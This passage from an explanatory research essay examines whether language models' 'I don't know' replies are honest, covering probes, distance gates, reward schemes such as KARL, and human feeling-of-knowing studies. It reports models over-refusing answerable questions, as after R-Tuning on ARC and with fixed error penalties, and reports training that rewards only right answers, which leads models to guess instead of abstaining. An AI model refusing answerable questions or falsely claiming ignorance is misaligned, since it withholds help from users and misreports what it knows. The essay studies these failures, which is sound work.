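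The best hidden state to read sometimes comes before the last one. For Llama 8B on school mathematics problems, it was in layer 27, several tokens before the end. An operator can find that position only by testing the signal on questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues chose not to use such questions, which limits the accuracy of their method.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

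With labelled questions, a researcher can train a probe to predict correctness directly. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, did this for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model answered 10,000 trivia questions, and the researchers recorded which answers were right. In one version of the method, the probe reads the hidden state x at the last token of the question. It learns a flat boundary, or hyperplane, that separates the questions the model got right from the others as well as possible. The signed distance from this boundary is

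d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

where w and b are what the probe has learned. A positive value predicts a right answer. In two dimensions, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point (3, 4) has a distance of 4, so the probe predicts a right answer with confidence. The point (1, 1) has a distance of only 0.4.

This is a distance from the line between success and failure, not from any set of texts. An and colleagues call the area near the line the "gray zone". Known and unknown questions overlap there, partly because some right answers were lucky guesses and some wrong ones were formatting failures. Their method, GeoDe, applies the probe to more trivia questions and keeps only the 25% farthest from the line. It then trains the model to answer the questions on the success side and reply "I don't know" to those on the failure side.

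They compared it with two methods that keep the gray zone. R-Tuning sorts the training questions by whether the model answered correctly, and Probe-Tuning sorts them by the probe's prediction. The score combines how well the trained model answers what the original model knew with how well it declines the rest, and 100 is perfect. For Llama 3:

| Test questions | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
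| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

Discarding the gray zone helped on every set, but all three methods did much worse outside the trivia questions they were trained on. The drop on SimpleQA doesn't prove that the probe fails on new kinds of question, because SimpleQA's developers also selected the questions to be hard. GeoDe's score there combines 94.8 for declining with 18.4 for answering. A high score for declining is easy to achieve, because a model that knows only 5% of the answers would score 97.4 for declining if it declined every question.

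These scores also measure the retrained model's behaviour, not the accuracy of the probe alone. Users can still ask ambiguous questions like those removed from the training data, and the model has to respond.

### Searching the training data for the fact

If the training corpus is open, a system can search it for the fact itself. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Unlike embedding distance, such a count can help a system tell whether a person's birthday is well documented or only the person is well known.

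A researcher testing a model can search for the correct answer, but a system in use has to take the model's answer and check whether any document supports it. Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer is too crude, because it would support the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The system has to read the passages to see whether they state the claim.

Finding no support for a fact is good evidence that the model does not know it if the fact is arbitrary, such as an obscure person's birthday, and the search is thorough. It is much weaker evidence if the model can infer or calculate the answer. A search by text embedding can also miss a passage that exists. In the test by Chang and colleagues, the ten nearest results lacked a supporting passage for about one fact in six.

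Finding a passage in the corpus that supports a fact doesn't show that the model learned the fact. In practice that may not matter, because a system that has found the passage can use it to answer. Corpus search is therefore more useful to researchers who study what models retain than to operators deciding when a model should abstain.

### Out-of-distribution scores without a reference set

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, February 2026) reports that two methods for detecting unfamiliar images also detect wrong answers by language models. This result might seem to support distance as a signal of what a model does not know. The paper treats each step of writing as a classification, in which the model chooses the next token from its vocabulary. The final layer holds a list of weights w for each token, and the token whose weights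 best match the current hidden state z gets the highest score.

The first method measures how closely z points in the direction of the chosen token's weights:

s = ‖w‖ · cos(w, z − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state over the training data. The second measures how far z would have to move for another token to win. If the chosen token has weights w₁ and a rival has w₂, and the layer adds no constants of its own, that distance is

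D = (w₁ − w₂) · z / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

The method divides D by the length of z − μ and averages the result over the most likely rivals. Both methods then average over all the tokens in the answer, and a low average suggests an error.

Neither score measures distance from the training data. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and μ = (0, 0). For z = (2, 1), the first score is 0.89 and the second is 0.71 divided by 2.24, or 0.32. Neither score changes for z = (20, 10), which is ten times as far from the average. Both depend on how clearly the hidden state favours one token over the others, so they are related to answer probability. They are also computed from the answer as the model writes it, not from the prompt.

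Training data could enter only through the average μ, which the researchers replaced with a value calculated from the weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, this value is zero. On a set of common-sense questions, the resulting AUROC was 0.661. When they instead computed the average from a reference set, the dataset's own training questions, the AUROC fell to 0.628, slightly below perplexity at 0.632. This is one comparison on one small model, and those questions are not the model's pretraining data.

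The scores themselves work fairly well on reasoning tasks. With the number of rivals tuned for each dataset, the second method had an AUROC of 0.692 on the common-sense questions and about 0.76 on two sets of mathematics problems. Semantic entropy, computed from three samples, had an AUROC of 0.606 to 0.647 on the same tasks. It relies on comparing several answers, which is hard when correct solutions can take different routes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the second method's advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. This limitation matters because an operator would most like to know whether a fact is missing on questions of that kind.

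### A check on the other signals

Distance may still help in deciding when to trust the other signals. Researchers test a signal on a particular set of questions, and the error rates they measure may not hold for other kinds. In the earlier example of a correctness probe, the point (30, 40) lies 49 units from the dividing line, so the probe would be extremely confident about it even if none of its training questions had a hidden state near that point. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score measured from those training questions would flag it.

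Brzezinka found that a change in wording alone can weaken a probe. The Polish questions about cities began "What is …?" and those about people began "Who is …?" A familiarity probe trained on one group of people and tested on another had an AUROC of at least 0.985. The AUROC fell to 0.637 in the 7-billion-parameter model when the probe was trained on cities and tested on athletes. When both kinds of question began "What do you know about …?", a probe trained on writers separated real cities from invented ones almost perfectly. But wording was not the only problem, because a probe trained on cities still reached only about 0.82 on writers in the two largest models.

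A model's own confidence can fail in a similar way. On distant program code, it hardly fell while accuracy dropped sharply. In such cases, the operator could treat a large distance from the questions used to test a signal as a sign that the signal's past accuracy may no longer apply. The system could then search for the answer or sample several more answers instead of relying on the probe.

This use of distance also needs testing. In Bielik, replacing the Polish for "Who is …?" with the English words did little harm to the probes' performance, although it may move the embedding at least as far as changing "who" to "what" does. If it does, distance would wrongly suggest that the probes had become unreliable, just as it can wrongly suggest that the model lacks knowledge. Brzezinka did not measure embedding distance in these experiments, so they don't show how often a warning based on distance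 would have been correct.

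## Is abstaining from an unfamiliar prompt an honest admission of ignorance?

A system that declines a prompt because it is far from the training data usually replies "I don't know". Unlike a distance score, this is a claim about what the system knows. If a distance test triggers that reply to "wots da capitl of frnce m8", the claim is false, because the model could have answered.

Some developers have public standards for how models should express uncertainty. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need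 to make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet these goals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document.

Users need to know why a system declined to answer so they can decide for themselves what to do next. If they are told "I don't know", they will probably look elsewhere, but they can reword the question if they are told "I'm not used to questions written like this".

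### Three conditions for an honest admission

"I don't know" means that the speaker lacks the answer, not that no answer exists or that the speaker would rather not give it. Under the definition used here, Gemma 2 9B could truthfully say it when asked who made the Volvo B58, even though a probe can find the right answer in the model's activations.

But a reply can be true by accident. A student who writes "I don't know" under every exam question without reading any of them will be right about some, but those replies don't report anything about the student's knowledge. With people, we would also ask whether the speaker believes the statement. It is unclear whether language models have beliefs in this sense, and a distance formula has none, so a practical test has to look at how the reply came about. An honest admission of ignorance should meet three conditions:

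1. The statement is true, so the model does not know the answer.
2. The statement has a basis that is good evidence of its truth.
3. That basis produced the statement.

The first condition is stricter than ordinary honesty, which allows for sincere mistakes. A person can honestly say "I don't know" and remember the answer a minute later. But a person who knows the answer can't admit to not knowing it, so a reply that meets only the other two conditions is an honest mistake rather than an admission of ignorance.

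Suppose a "distance gate" answers "I don't know" to every prompt far from the training data. The distance produced the reply, so the gate meets the third condition, but it can fail either of the others. The model cannot answer "hu woz postmastr of kirkby malham in 1931 m8", so the reply is true. If the developer then teaches the model the postmaster's name, and a separate network computes the embeddings, the distance stays the same. The system still replies "I don't know", which is now false. In standard spelling, the question would get through the gate whether or not the model had learned the name, because the gate responds to the spelling and not to what the model knows.

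Distance can be good evidence of ignorance in other settings. If a model has learned only English and French, a prompt in Finnish is probably both far from its reference set and beyond its abilities. Whether a gate meets the second condition therefore depends on the prompts it receives, and the operator has to check by counting.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. The model knows the answers to 700 and gets them right, and it gets the other 300 wrong. The distance test sorts them as follows:

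| | Near | Far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| The model does not know the answer | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The gate replies "I don't know" to all 150 far questions. That is true for 60 of them and false for the other 90, which the model can answer. Distance does carry some information, since the model can't answer 40% of far questions, compared with 30% of all questions. But it is still more likely than not to know the answer to a far question.

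The gate also lets through 240 questions that the model can't answer. Accuracy on the answered questions rises only from 70% to about 72% (610 of 850). If all 150 declined questions had been ones the model can't answer, accuracy would have risen to about 82%. The occasional refusals may even make the wrong answers more convincing, because a user who has seen the system decline some questions may assume that the answers it does give are correct.

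These numbers are invented, and a gate could do much better with a narrow model and very strange prompts. But for "I don't know" to be true at least 90% of the time, the questions far from the training data could include no more than six that the model knows, alongside the 60 it doesn't.

### Caution without ignorance

An operator could accept all of this and still defend the gate, because it can be right to decline a question even when one might be able to answer it. Liu and colleagues use a worst-case argument to recommend maximum uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, without showing that the classifier would be wrong about them. Likewise, a pharmacist may refuse to suggest a dose without seeing the patient's records, even if the dose that comes to mind is correct.

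Whether this defence works for the 1,000 questions depends on the cost of errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and a refusal is worth 0. The values of answering each group are

far questions: 90 − 60c

near questions: 610 − 240c

If the penalty for a wrong answer is c times the reward for a right one, answering the far questions is worthwhile when c is below 1.5, and answering the near ones is worthwhile when c is below about 2.5. Declining the far questions and answering the near ones is therefore the best policy only if c is between 1.5 and about 2.5. If c is lower, the system should answer everything. If c is higher, as it would be for medication doses, the system should decline the near questions as well or find a better way to tell which answers are wrong.

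A distance signal that tracked errors more closely would widen this range. Caution is also easier to justify if nobody has measured accuracy on prompts far from the training data, or if such prompts bring other risks, such as attempts to manipulate the system. But none of these reasons makes "I don't know" true.

### What a distance score can support

The gate could instead reply, "This question is unlike the ones my developers tested me on, so I can't say how reliable my answer would be." If the reference set consists of those test questions, the first half is true for all 150 far questions, at least in the sense of "unlike" that the embedding captures. The distance score is direct evidence for that half and also triggers the reply. All three conditions hold because the reply is now an admission of a lack of testing instead of a missing fact.

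A large distance from a convenient sample of web pages doesn't show that a question is unlike the ones the developers used for testing. The second half of the reply also becomes untrue once someone has measured accuracy on far questions. In the example, the operator could then give the more useful warning that the model gets about 60% of such questions right, compared with 72% of the others.

The system may not need to decline the far questions if it can answer them with a warning like that. Users would then get the 90 right answers and have a reason to check the 60 wrong ones. OpenAI aims to let users make informed decisions, and this approach fits that aim better than a refusal that gives the wrong reason.

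Users will read "I don't know" as coming from the same speaker who answered their last question, even if a separate filter produced it. The Model Spec defines the assistant as the entity that the user interacts with, and it notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them. A defender of the filter might object that the message isn't a claim about what the model knows, because the filter is a separate program, but that would be a good answer only if users could see the filter.

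The defender could then argue that the speaker is the whole system, including the filter, and that the system doesn't know the answers to far questions in the sense that the filter always stops it from producing them. By the same reasoning, a clerk whose manager has forbidden him to disclose a name could say that he doesn't know it. An honest clerk would say instead that he isn't allowed to give the name. The filter's message can likewise state the restriction, for example "This service can't handle questions like this one."

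### People also judge by familiarity

The gate may seem less odd compared with how people decide whether they know something. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) describes two experiments in which volunteers practised multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, they quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to compute it. The experimenters varied how often volunteers saw the complete problems and how often they saw the parts. Exposure to the parts predicted the judgments better than knowledge of the answer did. Someone who has often met 23 and 27 in other problems may therefore feel that they know 23 × 27 without having learned that it is 621.

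In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the two influences using pairs of words, with the first word as a cue for the second. Rating the cue for pleasantness beforehand made people more confident that they would know the missing word, but they recalled it no more often. Their recall improved when they had generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, but their confidence did not rise. The results were less clear in a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to either the cue or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

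So a person who says "I don't know" may also be responding to unfamiliar words. We usually call that person honest, and the gate might deserve the same description, but being honest doesn't make the evidence behind a judgment any better. These judgments are fallible in people too, and Koriat (1993) summarises the standard finding as prediction that is above chance but far from perfect.

People also do more than check for familiarity. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early and that, if the question is familiar enough, what the person can retrieve from memory affects it later. Someone who recognises the name of a village may try to recall its postmaster, fail and say "I don't know". A distance gate has only the first stage. Once a question counts as near,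 the gate lets the model answer without checking whether it can retrieve anything, which is how the 240 wrong answers in the example get through. Sampling several answers and comparing them is closer to the second stage.

### When training rewards guessing

A refusal from the model itself could have a better basis than one from a filter, because the model's computation can depend on what it has stored. But ordinary training does little to reward using that information. Kalai and colleagues blame grading that gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grading, a model with a 5% chance of being right would average 0.05 points by guessing and zero by declining, so it should always guess.

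In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of search queries, rewarding it with 1 point for each right answer and 0 for anything else. The model soon stopped declining to answer altogether, while its accuracy rose.

The obvious remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

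p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half. A model that learned this rule perfectly would decline to answer whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, and its refusals would depend on something close to knowledge.

Gao and colleagues found that training with these fixed rewards often led models to decline nearly everything. The training method samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one is a refusal, the average is −0.875, and the method reinforces the refusal because it scores higher. Early in training, many groups contained only errors and refusals, so the model learned to decline in general before it learned when to answer. Such a model is often right that it doesn't know the answer, but its reply no longer depends on the question.

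The method that Gao and colleagues propose, KARL, rewards a refusal only if none of the sampled responses to that question is correct. Otherwise it penalises refusals and errors equally. They compared it with other methods, including R-Tuning, the fine-tuning method that An and colleagues also used for comparison. The training questions were all search queries, and the researchers also tested the models on ARC, the set of multiple-choice science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages were:

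| Method | Search queries: right / declined / wrong | ARC: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no further training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
| Fixed reward with a penalty for errors | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

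R-Tuning's result on ARC is the most relevant to distance. The original model answered 81.7% of these questions correctly, but after R-Tuning it declined 87.8% of them. So at least 69.5% of the questions, about four fifths of those it declined, were ones it had previously answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, and the fine-tuning may have damaged some of the model's knowledge. Still, a likely explanation is that the model learned when to decline from search queries and then declined too often when the format changed. If so, a trained refusal can make the same mistake as a distance gate, rejecting questions the model can answer because they look unfamiliar.

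KARL largely avoided this, but like REIN it counts a question as known if even one response is correct. With 16 responses, a question the model gets right only 5% of the time would have a 56% chance of counting as known, and training would then penalise an accurate "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

### Which errors a model can learn to decline

Cheang and colleagues tested whether the kind of error affects how well a model can learn to decline. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, which don't depend much on the subject's name, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They paired the errors with refusals and left the correct answers unchanged. They then tested the model on 200 new questions of each kind, including associated errors, in which the model draws on a real but misleading connection to the subject:

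| How the model answered before fine-tuning | Refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unassociated error | 82% |
| Associated error | 28% |
| Correct answer | 29.5% |

The model learned to decline most questions about subjects it could recall little about. When it did recall something, it declined questions it had answered correctly about as often as questions it had got wrong, so those refusals don't help a user tell whether the model had the right answer. We would expect this if associated errors come from much the same process as correct answers.

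Even after training directly on associated errors, the model declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

How often these refusals are true depends on the subject's popularity. If the refusal rates are the same at every level of popularity, the earlier breakdown of Llama's answers implies that about 98% of its refusals would be true for the least popular people and about two thirds for the most popular. The first figure is high largely because Llama was nearly always wrong about those people. A user has much less reason to believe "I don't know" about a celebrity than about an obscure person.

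### Refusals that respond to familiarity

Brzezinka tested more directly whether familiarity affects refusals, using Gemma 4 12B and the athletes from the first Bielik study. Brzezinka shifted the model's internal activity along a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When the shift made well-known athletes seem less familiar, refusals rose from about a quarter of the questions to all of them. When it made obscure and invented athletes seem more familiar, the model stopped refusing and wrote fluent biographies.

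The second half of this result is more informative than the first, because no shift could give the model true facts about an invented athlete. The shift changed only whether the model answered. Making a real athlete seem unfamiliar, by contrast, might also have prevented the model from recalling the facts, in which case its "I don't know" would have been accurate at that moment.

The evidence comes from one model and 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes. Brzezinka also applied the shift throughout the answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model normally uses this signal to decide whether to decline. It does show that changing familiarity can switch refusals on or off without a matching change in what the model has learned.

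Refusals also depended on the topic. In the larger set of Polish subjects, Gemma 4 declined between 52% and 64% of the questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka describes this as caution about biographies rather than a pure test of knowledge. Many of the refusals may have reflected real ignorance, since the model was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 subjects it mostly answered. But if a model declines because a question is about a person, the refusal doesn't show whether it has learned that person's details.

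In other cases, a model has a usable signal, but its refusals don't reflect it. In an informal experiment in 2026, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. The unanswerable questions included requests for predictions and questions that contradicted themselves. The model declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals didn't indicate which questions had answers.

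This gap is weaker evidence about missing facts than it first appears. Nobody knows the answer to a question about the distant future, and the wording often makes that obvious, so the probe may have learned to recognise types of question. Some refusals on answerable questions may also have been correct, because the model might not have known the answers. A small language model decided which responses counted as refusals, and only 15 examples were checked by hand. Still, the experiment shows that information in a model's activations need not influence what it tells the user. A good probe therefore doesn't by itself make the model's refusals honest. The operator has to use the probe's output to decide when the model declines.

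### Saying less instead of nothing

A person who doesn't know a cyclist's birthplace may still know that he is Australian. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) propose that models should do what people do in this situation and give a less specific answer that is still true. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to be as informative as a conversation requires while saying only what they have grounds for. When these aims conflict, a cooperative speaker gives less detail.

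Srinivas and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on incomplete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", with either a real name or an invented one of similar background. In the models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe usually distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Another probe could predict whether the model was about to give a specific answer or a general one. But the models usually gave specific answers for both real and invented names.

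The researchers also compared the probabilities that models gave to ready-made completions, in case a model had chosen a specific opening word and then had to continue from it. Smaller models preferred general completions, but larger ones preferred specific completions, even when the specific ones were false and a true general one was available. The researchers suggest that larger models may have learned this preference from encyclopedias and news, which usually give details.

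Pythia was trained only to continue text, not to help a user or admit uncertainty, so current chat models may behave quite differently. The test also makes giving a general answer look easier than it is, because some of the general completions were phrases such as "his hometown". "He was born in his hometown" is uninformative because it is true of nearly everyone.

When a model can't answer in full, a useful response still includes the part it knows. Suppose a model, sampled repeatedly, names Melbourne as someone's birthplace 40% of the time, Geelong 30%, Ballarat 20% and Sydney 10%. If those shares match the real probabilities, "Melbourne" is right 40% of the time. The first three cities are all in the state of Victoria, so "somewhere in Victoria" is right 90% of the time, and "Australia" is right every time. The system could answer "Victoria" and accurately admit that it doesn't know the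 city.

A more general answer can still be wrong. A model that places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago would also be wrong if it answered "Illinois", and only "the United States" would be general enough. The system has to choose a level of generality at which its likely answers agree and are also right. Distance from a reference set can't guide that choice because it describes only the question, not the possible answers.
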